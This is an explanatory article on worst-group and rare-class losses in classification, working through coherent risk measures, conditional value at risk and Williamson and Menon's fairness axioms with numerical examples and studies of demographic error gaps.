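# Worst-group and rare-class losses in classification: tail-risk objectives for fairness and for long-tailed data

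## Average loss and the losses of groups and classes

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for an X-ray, or the name of a species for a photograph of an animal. Developers usually train a classifier to minimise its average error over a large set of labelled examples. Small demographic groups and rare classes supply few of these examples, so a classifier can do badly on them while its average error stays low. Training with a tail-risk objective instead minimises a quantity that combines a separate loss for each group or class and gives more weight to the highest losses. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) connected this idea to the mathematics of financial risk, including conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share of outcomes.

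### How average-loss training works

A classifier f takes the features x of an example, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a prediction f(x). A loss function compares the prediction with the true label y and gives a number that is larger for worse predictions. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over many examples is the error rate, so a classifier that makes 145 mistakes on 1,000 examples has an average zero-one loss of 0.145.

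The zero-one loss is poorly suited to training because a tiny change in a classifier's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, rarely flips a predicted label. The loss therefore stays flat and provides no direction for improvement. Developers instead train on a smooth substitute, most often cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Evaluations usually use error rates instead. A classifier can lower its cross-entropy without reducing its error rate by becoming more confident about examples it already classifies correctly.

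Given n training examples, average-loss training chooses the classifier that minimises

(1/n) × [loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n].

Minimising the average loss over n training examples is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every example has the same weight, 1/n, regardless of whom it describes or how common its label is.

A classifier with a low training loss can still predict badly on new data if it overfits, meaning that it fits accidental details of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. The resulting errors can fall mostly on a minority of examples. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2022) showed this with artificial data. Each example had one feature that reliably determined the label, one misleading feature that agreed with the label in most examples, and 1,200 features of pure noise. A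 classifier trained to minimise average loss relied on the misleading feature for the majority and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. It did badly on the exceptions in new data, although the reliable feature alone was enough to classify nearly everything correctly.

### Splitting the loss by attribute, by label, or by both

A group is a set of examples that share an attribute, such as the patient's sex or the hospital that took the image. A class is one of the labels that the classifier must predict. The group loss is the average loss over the examples in one group, and the class loss is the average loss over the examples whose true label is a given class.

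The overall loss follows directly from these. Suppose that k groups cover all the examples without overlap, and that group 1 has a share p₁ of the examples and an average loss L₁, and so on. The losses in a group add up to its number of examples times its average loss. Adding these totals and dividing by n gives

overall loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₖLₖ.

The overall loss is the average of the group losses, each weighted by the group's share. Williamson and Menon use this identity for groups, and Xu, Dan and colleagues (2020) use it for classes in *Class-Weighted Classification*.

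How the data are split determines which failures are visible. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers use to test whether a classifier can recognise blond hair. Idrissi and colleagues count 162,770 training images, of which 22,880 show blond women and 1,387 show blond men. On these images, a classifier that labelled every man "not blond" and classified every woman correctly would have an overall error rate of 0.9 per cent. Splitting by attribute would give an error rate of 2.0 per cent for men, and splitting by true label would give 5.7 per cent for the class "blond". Only splitting by both would reveal the 100 per cent error rate for blond men. For this reason, much of the research on worst-group accuracy, including that of Idrissi and colleagues, treats each combination of attribute and label as a separate group.

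### Four groups and their mean

In this example with invented numbers, a dataset consists of four groups, and a classifier has the following losses on them.

| Group | Share of examples | Group loss | Share × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| B | 25% | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| C | 10% | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| D | 5% | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| All | 100% | | 0.145 |

The mean is 0.145, close to the loss of group B, while group D has a loss of 0.40. Large changes in D's loss barely move the mean. If D's loss doubles to 0.80, the mean rises to 0.165. If D's loss falls to zero, the mean drops to 0.125, the same drop that would result from A's loss falling from 0.10 to 0.067.

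Suppose a second classifier lowers A's loss to 0.08 and raises D's by half, to 0.60, with B and C unchanged. Its mean loss is 0.143, lower than the first classifier's, so training on average loss favors it. A group with a small share of the data can still have a low loss. If the patterns that work for A also work for D, D benefits from all of A's examples. D's loss can be high when the two groups pull the parameters in different directions, or when classifying D correctly depends on patterns found only in its own few examples.

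The equal-weighted average, also called the balanced average, counts every group the same regardless of its share. It is (0.10 + 0.14 + 0.30 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.235 for the first classifier and 0.28 for the second, so the preference reverses. This average multiplies the weight of each example in D by 5 and that of each example in A by about 0.42, so one example from D counts as much as twelve from A. Xu and colleagues study a general form of this weighting for classes, allowing any non-negative multipliers whose share-weighted average is 1. Ordinary average loss is the case in which all the multipliers equal 1.

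### A demographic gap in chest X-rays

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps in 117 classifiers for chest X-rays. Each classifier looked for one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, and used image features from one of nine public neural networks. It scored every image and reported the finding when the score reached a threshold that was the same for all patients. The researchers compared race groups within each of two hospitals.

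In one hospital, the false positive rate, the proportion of images without the finding that the classifier flags, differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the 117 classifiers. The median gap was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. In the other hospital, 54 classifiers had a significant gap, with a median of 6. But no classifier in either hospital differed significantly between race groups in ranking, meaning how reliably it scored images with the finding above images without it. Some groups' scores were higher overall, so a shared threshold produced more false alarms for them. The groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed findings.

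Definitions of fairness differ on whether a pattern like this one is unfair. Equal group loss requires the same average loss in every group, which for the zero-one loss means the same error rate. Demographic parity requires the classifier to report the finding equally often in every group, even if the true rates differ. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal rates of missed findings, so two groups with the same error rate can still violate it if one has mostly false positives and the other mostly missed findings.

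Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern in 299 more classifiers, some of them built on networks trained on race-balanced data. They suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining, although they did not test whether this removes the gap.

Moving a threshold can also shift a gap from one kind of error to another. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the face-search software behind the UK's Police National Database. Police run about 25,000 searches a month on the database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). At a threshold of 0.8, when the person searched for was not in the test's reference database, the software wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04 per cent of searches for White subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4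 per cent for Black men. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches for any group. But when the person was in the reference database, the software found them in 98 per cent of searches for Asian subjects, 91 per cent for White subjects and 87 per cent for Black subjects.

### Long-tailed data and missed rare classes

In long-tailed data, a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have very few. The name comes from the shape of a chart that lists the classes from most to least common. *CUE* (2026), a paper on long-tailed recognition, gives figures for two standard image collections. ImageNet-LT has about 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 images per class. iNaturalist 2018 covers 8,142 species, with 2 to 1,000 images each. Researchers commonly report separate results for many-shot classes (more than 100 training images), medium-shot classes (20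 to 100) and few-shot classes (fewer than 20).

The test sets for these collections have the same number of images per class, so overall test accuracy weights all classes equally. Average-loss training on the long-tailed training set instead minimises a mean that weights each class by its number of training images, so the largest class of ImageNet-LT counts 256 times as much as the smallest.

However, an average with equal class weights can still obscure the worst classes. With 1,000 classes, complete failure on one lowers average accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Even a gain across all the few-shot classes may not raise the balanced average. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), retraining the final part of a network to compensate for class frequency raised few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 38.2 to 45.1 per cent,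 but overall accuracy fell from 51.0 to 49.4 per cent because the many-shot classes got worse.

Medical images also have a long tail, and the rare classes may matter most to a patient. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, trained a network to recognise 40 findings in chest X-rays and tested it on 78,946 images. An image can show several findings, so the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each. The 13 rarest findings each had between 48 and 454 positive cases in the test set. For a finding with 48 cases, a classifier that always predicts "no" is right on 99.9 per cent of the images.

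With ordinary cross-entropy training, the network missed 86 per cent of the positive cases of these 13 findings on average, and 96 per cent in the race group with the worst result. Thresholds explain part of this. Pham and colleagues chose new thresholds for the rare findings to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-off group while keeping at least 5 per cent of the alarms correct. The average share of missed cases then fell to 77 per cent.

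## What a rule for combining group losses should satisfy

The share-weighted mean and the equal-weighted average are two rules for turning a list of group losses into one number that training can minimise. Williamson and Menon call such a rule an aggregator. Many others are possible, but some have faults. For example, one natural choice can give a classifier a worse score for helping a small group. To exclude such rules, Williamson and Menon listed seven properties that an aggregator should have.

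### The mean plus a penalty for spread

Suppose someone draws a group at random, with a probability equal to its share of the examples, and writes down its loss. The result is a random variable, L, which takes the value L₁ with probability p₁, L₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Its mean is the overall loss. Williamson and Menon call a classifier perfectly fair if it achieves equal group loss, which makes L constant, and approximately fair if the spread of L is below a chosen limit. For training, they propose minimising

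R(L) = mean(L) + λ × S(L),

where S is some measure of spread and λ is a positive number that sets how much spread counts. The mean has to stay in the formula because a classifier that fails every group equally has no spread at all.

The standard deviation is an obvious candidate for S. In the earlier example with four groups, the mean is 0.145 and the standard deviation is 0.083, so with λ = 1 the score is 0.228.

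Williamson and Menon stated axioms for R and worked out which measures of spread satisfy them, rather than choosing a measure by intuition. The axioms come from the theory of financial risk. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) traces this theory to the problem of how much money banks and insurers should reserve against future losses. In that setting, the random variable is the loss on an investment, which has a value for each possible future. For group losses, groups replace the futures, and each group's share replaces a probability.

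### The seven axioms

The rule should be convex, meaning that if we average the group losses of two classifiers, the score of the result must not exceed the average of their scores. The same must hold for any weighted average. Taking the second-highest of three group losses as the score is not convex. It gives 0 to both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), although each list contains a group that the classifier fails completely. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), scores 0.5. Williamson and Menon mainly want convexity because without it a developer could lower the score just by dividing the population more finely.

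Positive homogeneity requires that multiplying every loss by a positive factor multiplies the score by the same factor. The choice between two classifiers then doesn't depend on the unit in which loss is measured. The entropic risk measure, ln[p₁ exp(L₁) + … + pₖ exp(Lₖ)], lacks this property. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one classifier has cross-entropy losses of 0.72 and 0.72 while a second has losses of 0 and 1.1. With natural logarithms, the entropic scores are 0.72 and 0.69, so the second classifier has the lower, better score. Computing the cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms multiplies every loss by 1.44, which changes the scores to 1.04 and 1.08, and now the first does.

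A rule is monotone if lowering some group losses without raising any others never raises the score. Without this property, training can improve the score by making the classifier worse for one group without helping any other. If the rule is also convex, and each group loss is convex in the classifier's parameters, then the score is convex in those parameters too. This makes training easier because any local minimum is a global minimum. The guarantee covers linear classifiers with standard losses but not neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters.

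Lower semicontinuity requires that if a sequence of loss lists converges to a limit, and none of their scores exceeds some number C, the limit's score does not exceed C either. An aggregator that adds 1 to the mean as soon as any group's loss reaches 0.5 violates this condition. If the mean kept falling as one group's loss rose towards 0.5, training could get ever closer to the best score without any classifier attaining it. With a finite number of groups, every convex aggregator with finite scores is continuous, so the condition matters only when there are infinitely many groups, such as one for each exact income.

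Adding the same constant to every group's loss doesn't change the differences between groups, so the combined score should rise by exactly that constant. This property is called translation invariance, and the root mean square lacks it. For example, with two groups of equal size, a classifier with losses of 0 and 1 has a root mean square of 0.71, which is worse than the 0.6 of a classifier with a loss of 0.6 on both groups. After adding 10 to every loss, the scores are 10.51 and 10.6, so the first classifier now ranks better.

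Aversity requires the score to be strictly above the mean whenever the group losses differ. When the losses are all equal, the score is their common value, which follows from the axioms already described. So if two classifiers have the same mean loss and only one has equal losses across groups, that one gets the lower score. Aversity excludes the ordinary mean, which satisfies the other six axioms.

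Finally, law invariance means that the score depends only on which losses occur and how much weight each has, so swapping the losses of two equally large groups leaves it unchanged. Without this axiom, an aggregator could count an error against one group more heavily than the same error against another of the same size. Swapping the losses of groups of different sizes can still change the score, because it changes how many people bear each loss. For example, if 5 per cent of people have a loss of 0.40 and 60 per cent have a loss of 0.10, a swap would give the higher loss to the 60 per cent.

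Williamson and Menon consider positive homogeneity desirable but not essential, and argue that relaxing any of the other six conditions causes problems. They do not claim that aggregators outside their list are illegitimate.

### Coherent measures are worst-case averages

The first five axioms, from convexity to translation invariance, define a coherent risk measure. The term comes from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposed four properties for measuring financial risk. *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) explains that lower semicontinuity was not among them because it held automatically in the original setting. A coherent rule need not favor equal losses across groups. The ordinary mean is coherent, and so is a rule that returns the loss of one chosen group and ignores the rest.

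Every coherent measure can be written in a second way, known as its dual form:

R(L) = the largest value of q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₖLₖ over all weightings q in a set Q.

The weights in each weighting are non-negative and add up to 1, so the score is the worst weighted average that the set permits.

The axioms imply this form. A convex, lower semicontinuous function is the upper envelope of the affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) that lie below it. Positive homogeneity removes the constants, which leaves expressions of the form q₁L₁ + … + qₖLₖ. Monotonicity excludes negative weights, because they would let a rise in one group's loss lower the score. Adding C to every loss adds C times the sum of the weights, and translation invariance requires this to equal C, so the weights must sum to 1. Conversely, the worst weighted average over any set of such weightings satisfies all five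 axioms.

Choosing an aggregator therefore means choosing Q. If Q contains only the groups' actual shares, the score is the mean loss. If Q contains every possible weighting, the worst one puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so the score is the maximum loss. Aversity requires Q to contain the actual shares and all weightings sufficiently close to them.

The dual form means that if a classifier has a score of 0.2 and the population changes to any mix of groups in Q, its average loss will be at most 0.2, as long as the loss within each group stays the same. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, use this interpretation to connect coherent measures with distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst of several possible data distributions.

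### Which penalties for spread are coherent

Subtracting the mean from an averse risk measure leaves a measure of spread, S(L) = R(L) − mean(L), and adding the mean gives the risk measure back. Williamson and Menon take from Rockafellar and Uryasev's work on risk (2013) a theorem that makes this a one-to-one correspondence. On one side are the risk measures that are convex, lower semicontinuous and averse, and that return C when every loss is C. On the other are the deviation measures, which are convex and lower semicontinuous, equal zero when all losses are the same, and are positive otherwise. R is positively homogeneous exactly when S is. It is monotone exactly when

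S(L) ≤ max(L) − mean(L) for every list of losses L.

For R to be monotone, the penalty must never exceed the distance from the mean to the worst group's loss. Raising every group's loss to the worst one gives a constant list whose score is that worst loss, and a monotone R cannot have been higher before. The converse holds if R is convex and positively homogeneous. Suppose its score never exceeds the maximum, and let L′ be a list in which no group's loss is higher than in L. Convexity and positive homogeneity together give R(L′) ≤ R(L) + R(L′ − L). No entry of L′ − L is positive, so its score is at most zero, and R(L′) ≤ R(L).

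The standard deviation fails this test. Suppose one group has a share of 0.9, another has a share of 0.1, and both have a loss of 1. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the score with λ = 1 is 1. If a new classifier reduces the small group's loss to 0 and leaves the large group's loss unchanged, the mean falls to 0.9 but the standard deviation rises to 0.3, so the score rises to 1.2. To pass the test, the penalty could be at most 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

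Williamson and Menon also conclude that the mean plus standard deviation violates their axioms, but they wrongly name convexity as the axiom that fails, in a remark left unchanged in the published version. The measure fails monotonicity. It is convex because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. Grechuk and colleagues, who include Rockafellar and Uryasev, give it as a prominent example of a measure that is convex but not monotone.

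The failure can still make the training problem non-convex. Suppose a classifier has a single parameter w, the large group's loss is 1 for every w, and the small group's loss is w². Both losses are convex functions of w. For w between −1 and 1, the mean plus standard deviation is 1.2 − 0.2w², which is highest at w = 0, where the small group's loss is 0. Training would move w to 1 or −1, raising the small group's loss to 1 without lowering the large group's loss.

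The problem arises for groups that do much better than average. In the training objective, a small change in group i's loss has the effective weight

pᵢ × [1 + λ × (Lᵢ − mean) / standard deviation],

which is negative when the group's loss is more than 1/λ standard deviations below the mean. With two groups of different sizes and λ = 1, this happens whenever the smaller group has the lower loss. A smaller λ avoids it. If p is the share of the smallest group, the measure is monotone as long as λ is at most √(p/(1−p)), which is 0.33 for a share of 10 per cent and 0.23 for 5 per cent. For two equal groups the limit is 1, and at that limit the mean plus standard deviation is exactly the larger of the two losses. Williamson and Menon illustrate the standard deviation with a formula that holds only for two equal groups, so their own example is coherent for any λ up to 1.

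### The candidates and their sets of weightings

A simple repair is to penalise only losses above the mean. The mean plus upper semideviation is

mean + κ × [p₁ max(L₁ − mean, 0) + … + pₖ max(Lₖ − mean, 0)],

with κ between 0 and 1. In the example with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, helping the small group now lowers the score from 1 to 0.99 when κ = 1. Dentcheva and Tian use this measure to combine losses in problems with several groups and classes.

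Its weightings change the shares only modestly. Groups with losses above the mean gain weight and the others lose it, but no group's weight can exceed 1 + κ times its share. In the four-group example, the smallest group's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.0925. A version that uses the root mean square of the deviations can give that group a weight of up to 0.26.

Spectral measures are weighted averages of conditional values at risk (CVaRs) with different tail fractions, such as half the mean plus half the average over the worst-off fifth. They rank the groups from worst to best and weight each group's loss by its share of the population times a factor that never increases down the ranking. An average of coherent measures is also coherent, so a developer can combine the worst group's loss with the population's mean loss without checking the axioms again.

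The entropic risk measure is convex, monotone and translation-invariant, but it depends on the unit of the losses. When losses are small, it barely differs from the mean, as in the four-group example, where it is 0.149. Multiplying the losses by 10 before applying it and dividing the result by 10 gives 0.200. In its dual form, the entropic measure permits every weighting but subtracts a penalty for departing from the actual shares. The unit matters because this penalty does not grow with the losses. The entropic value at risk is coherent because it replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), a standard measure of how far the weights q are from the shares p.

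The table shows the value of each coherent candidate for the two classifiers compared earlier, with tail fraction α = 0.2 and κ = 1. The second classifier is slightly better than the first for the largest group and much worse for the smallest.

| Aggregator | Formula | Weightings in Q | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p₁L₁ + … + pₖLₖ | only the shares p | 0.145 | 0.143 |
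| Mean plus upper semideviation | as above | qᵢ = pᵢ(1 + zᵢ − mean of z), with each zᵢ from 0 to κ | 0.173 | 0.182 |
| Spectral: half mean, half CVaR | weighted average of CVaRs | the same average of their weightings | 0.215 | 0.239 |
| CVaR | average over the worst-off share α | each qᵢ at most pᵢ/α | 0.285 | 0.335 |
| Entropic value at risk | lowest value, over t > 0, of t × {ln(1/α) + ln[p₁ exp(L₁/t) + … + pₖ exp(Lₖ/t)]} | divergence from p at most ln(1/α) | 0.342 | 0.477 |
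| Maximum | largest loss | all weightings | 0.400 | 0.600 |

Only the mean gives the second classifier the better score. The other rules penalise it by amounts ranging from less than 0.01 for the upper semideviation to 0.2 for the maximum.

By default, all of these measures except the maximum weight each group by its share, so a group's size limits its influence on the score. Williamson and Menon also start from the shares but allow any other fixed weights, and their formula for training classifiers weights all groups equally. The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of aggregator. With equal weights, the smallest of the four groups starts at 0.25, and the upper semideviation raises this to 0.375, about four times its weight under share weighting. The maximum is the same under both weightings.

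### Whether it should matter which group is worst off

Law invariance is the most debatable of the seven axioms. Suppose two groups are the same size, and one has historically faced discrimination. One classifier has a loss of 0.30 for that group and 0.10 for the other, and a second classifier has the reverse. Every law-invariant aggregator that weights the groups by their shares gives the two classifiers the same score.

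Williamson and Menon briefly defend this indifference as clearly desirable in a measure of fairness. A fuller argument could start from John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of society without knowing who they will be. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) use it in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* to justify measures of fairness based on social welfare. Someone behind the veil is equally likely to belong to either group, so if an error does the same harm in both, they have no reason to prefer one classifier to the other.

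But the harm may differ. A wrongly refused loan can do more damage to someone whose family has been shut out of credit for generations. This is an objection to the loss function, which counts every wrongful refusal equally. A developer can answer it by assigning a higher loss to the more harmful error, and the aggregator can remain law-invariant. The axiom is in question only if the group has a special claim even when the harm is equal, for instance because society owes it redress.

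Williamson and Menon allow for such a claim elsewhere in their paper. They suggest that someone who considers one group more important to treat well could give it a weight of 0.9 and the other group 0.1, whatever their actual shares. If the group with a history of discrimination gets the 0.9, the mean loss in the example is 0.28 for the classifier that does worse on that group and 0.12 for the other classifier. The aggregator is still law-invariant with respect to the new weights, but the weights now depend on the group's identity. The axiom therefore constrains developers much less than it appears to if they can choose the weights.

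Changing these weights doesn't affect the maximum, which already permits every weighting. A developer using the maximum can instead restrict Q, for example by requiring that the group always have a weight of at least 0.25. The score is then 0.25 times that group's loss plus 0.75 times the largest loss, and it satisfies all five axioms of coherence.

None of these choices corrects for biased labels. If the labels record the decisions of lenders who discriminated against a group, a classifier that repeats those decisions has a low loss on that group. The group then looks well served, whichever aggregator the developer uses.

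## Conditional value at risk over group losses

Williamson and Menon turn one of these coherent measures, conditional value at risk (CVaR), into a training objective. For group losses, CVaR is the average loss over the worst-off share of the population, and the tail fraction α sets the size of that share. When α is 1, CVaR is the mean loss, and when α is small enough, it is the largest group loss, so a developer can move between these two objectives by changing α.

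Papers in finance and optimisation also call CVaR the superquantile, expected shortfall or average value at risk. Many of them, like Williamson and Menon's, write α for 1 minus the tail fraction, so their α = 0.9 is a tail fraction of 0.1. Here α means the tail fraction unless the text says otherwise.

### Three equivalent definitions

To compute CVaR as a tail average, rank the groups from the highest loss to the lowest and go down the list until they make up a share α of the population. If the last group takes the total past α, count only as much of it as is needed. In the example with four groups, the worst-off 25 per cent consists of all of D (5 per cent), all of C (10 per cent) and 10 of B's 25 percentage points, so

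CVaR = (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.14) / 0.25 = 0.256.

Counting only part of B makes a large difference here because there are only four losses. It would make little difference with thousands of distinct losses. Williamson and Menon define CVaR as the average of the losses above a quantile, and note that they gloss over groups that straddle the cut. Taken literally, their definition would leave B out and give 0.333, while counting all of B would give 0.213. Royset warns that this point sometimes causes confusion.

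The ranking uses group averages, so a person in group A with a high loss does not enter the tail. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) attributes this use of CVaR to research on fairness and distinguishes it from CVaR over the losses of individual examples.

The second definition uses a threshold ρ. CVaR is the smallest value, over all choices of ρ, of

ρ + (1/α) × [p₁ max(L₁ − ρ, 0) + … + pₖ max(Lₖ − ρ, 0)].

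The part in square brackets is the average amount by which the group losses exceed ρ, often written E[(L − ρ)₊]. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), used this formula to choose investment portfolios. It removes the need to rank the losses first. Training can adjust ρ together with the classifier's parameters, and the objective is convex in both if each group loss is convex in the parameters. Their proof assumed that losses vary continuously, and later work extended it to other cases, such as a small number of groups.

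Like every coherent measure, CVaR also has a dual form, which is the largest value of q₁L₁ + … + qₖLₖ over all weightings in which no group's weight exceeds its share divided by α. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) defines CVaR over subgroups this way. With α = 0.25, a group's weight can be at most four times its share. If the group losses don't change, the average loss therefore stays at or below 0.256 in any population where C makes up at most 40 per cent and D at most 20 per cent.

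Royset illustrates the dual form with two decision-makers who always reach the same assessment. One trusts the stated probabilities but wants to avoid bad outcomes, so uses CVaR. The other cares only about the average but suspects the probabilities are wrong, so assumes the worst ones the caps allow.

### Why the definitions agree

Take any permitted weighting q and any threshold ρ. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted average of the losses is

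ρ + q₁(L₁ − ρ) + … + qₖ(Lₖ − ρ).

Removing the negative terms, which belong to groups with losses below ρ, cannot lower this sum. Raising the remaining weights to their caps of pᵢ/α cannot lower it either, and gives the threshold formula. So for every ρ, the threshold formula is at least as large as any permitted weighted average. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) proves the equivalence by establishing this bound and then showing that some permitted weighted average equals the formula at some ρ.

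They are equal when every group with a loss above ρ has its full cap, every group with a loss below ρ has no weight, and any remaining weight goes to groups with a loss of exactly ρ. We can find such a weighting by giving the worst group its full cap, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. The right ρ is the loss of the last group to receive weight. Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Superquantiles at Work* that this is the standard solution to the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the most valuable goods first and may take part of an item. The tail average gives each group the same weights, so all three definitions have the same value.

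For α = 0.25, the last group to receive weight is B, so ρ = 0.14. The threshold formula gives

0.14 + 4 × (0.10 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.26) = 0.256.

Other thresholds give higher values, such as 0.28 for ρ = 0.10 and 0.32 for ρ = 0.30. As ρ increases, the value falls while groups with losses above ρ make up more than a share α of the population, and rises once they make up less.

In finance, the loss at the edge of the tail is called the value at risk, which here is 0.14. It is a poor aggregator because it does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. If D's loss doubled to 0.80, the value at risk would still be 0.14, while CVaR would rise from 0.256 to 0.336.

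### How the weights move with the tail fraction

The table shows each group's weight in the example, first when groups count in proportion to their shares and then when all four count equally.

| Weighting | α | A (loss 0.10) | B (0.14) | C (0.30) | D (0.40) | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By share | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.145 |
| By share | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.190 |
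| By share | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.256 |
| By share | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| By share | 0.05 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.235 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| Equal | 0.25 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |

Share-weighted CVaR can put much of its weight on groups that are not doing badly. At α = 0.25, B has twice the weight of D, although B's loss is slightly below the population mean. B is in the tail because 60 per cent of people have a lower loss, and it is large enough to make up the rest of the tail after C and D are included.

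### Counting people or counting groups

The tail fraction α is a share of people under share weights and a share of the list of groups under equal weights. With k equally weighted groups, any α up to 1/k gives the maximum group loss. The same α can therefore give very different values of CVaR. At α = 0.25, CVaR is 0.256 with share weights and 0.40 with equal weights.

With share weights, a group with 1 per cent of the population has a weight of at most 0.04 at α = 0.25. Even if its loss rose from 0.10 to 1, CVaR would rise by at most 0.036. Share weights may suit a developer who wants protection against moderate changes in the population. Equal weights fit the view that each group has the same claim to a good classifier, whatever its size.

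But equal weights make the score depend on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose someone splits A into two groups that both have a loss of 0.10. The share-weighted CVaR stays the same, but the equal-weighted CVaR at α = 0.5 falls from 0.35 to 0.308, even though the classifier hasn't changed. CVaR's convexity doesn't rule this out, because the split also changes the group weights.

Williamson and Menon don't explain why their general objective starts from share weights while their training formula uses equal ones. Their paper also contains a slip that could mislead someone implementing the method. They say that with n equally weighted groups, CVaR is the average of the nα largest losses whenever nα is a whole number. This is correct if α is the tail fraction, but their α is 1 minus the tail fraction, so the number of losses should be n(1 − α). For ten groups and α = 0.9 in their notation,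 CVaR is the single largest loss, but their formula averages the nine largest. The slip doesn't affect their proposed training objective, which has the correct factor.

### Rawls's maximin and Harsanyi's impartial observer

Williamson and Menon connect the two extremes of α with two principles of justice. As α approaches 0, minimising CVaR means choosing the classifier whose worst group loss is lowest, which corresponds to John Rawls's maximin principle of ranking social arrangements by the position of the worst-off. At α = 1, it means choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss. This corresponds to the principle of the economist John Harsanyi, whose impartial observer, behind a veil of ignorance, prefers the society with the highest average well-being.

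Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about how to choose behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls held that people there have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. The maximum group loss fits this view because it doesn't depend on the groups' shares. Harsanyi's observer does use probabilities, which *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) describes as an equal chance of being anyone.

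That assumption supports weighting each group by its share of the population. Williamson and Menon instead associate Harsanyi with equal weights for all groups. Under equal weights, an observer would be as likely to end up in group D as in group A, although A has twelve times as many people.

The analogy is also limited because Rawls and Harsanyi were concerned with how well people's lives go, and a classifier's errors affect only part of that. In addition, a group loss is an average, so even a classifier with the lowest possible worst-group loss can fail some individuals completely.

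### The case for values in between

An example from Heidari and colleagues shows what can go wrong at each extreme, the mean and maximin. It compares models by the benefits they give five people, so higher numbers are better. One model gives everyone 0.8. Another gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, which also average 0.8, so the two models rank equally by the mean. A third gives 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Maximin, which ranks models by their lowest benefit, places the first model above the third because one person would lose 0.02, even though each of the others would gain at least 0.1.

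CVaR handles both comparisons well at intermediate tail fractions. When applied to benefits, it averages over the people who benefit least. At α = 0.4, which covers two of the five people, the equal model scores 0.80, the unequal model with the same mean scores 0.55, and the third model scores 0.84. The third model scores higher than the equal one at every tail fraction above 0.24.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives a philosophical argument for such intermediate positions. Suppose a policy leaves 20 per cent of people with a well-being of 1, 50 per cent with 4, 29 per cent with 6 and 1 per cent with 7. The average is 4.01, so under Harsanyi's principle this policy is better than one that gives everyone 4. Buchak argues that it can be rational to give worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, and that reasonable people differ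 in how much more. But someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident gives the worst case too much weight. This reasoning, applied behind the veil, supports a rule that gives some weight to everyone and more to the worse-off.

CVaR meets the first of these conditions but not the second, because people outside the tail have no weight. In the four-group example with α = 0.25, A contains most of the population, but its loss could rise from 0.10 to 0.14 without changing CVaR. A mixture of the mean and CVaR, one of the aggregators Dentcheva and Tian offer, avoids this. If the mean and CVaR are weighted equally, A has a weight of 0.30, and the same rise increases the score by 0.012.

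The maximum also has practical disadvantages. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023), which applies CVaR to the gaps between groups, points out that the maximum can depend on an event of vanishing probability, such as belonging to a tiny group. CVaR is more lenient and lets the auditor decide how much each group counts.

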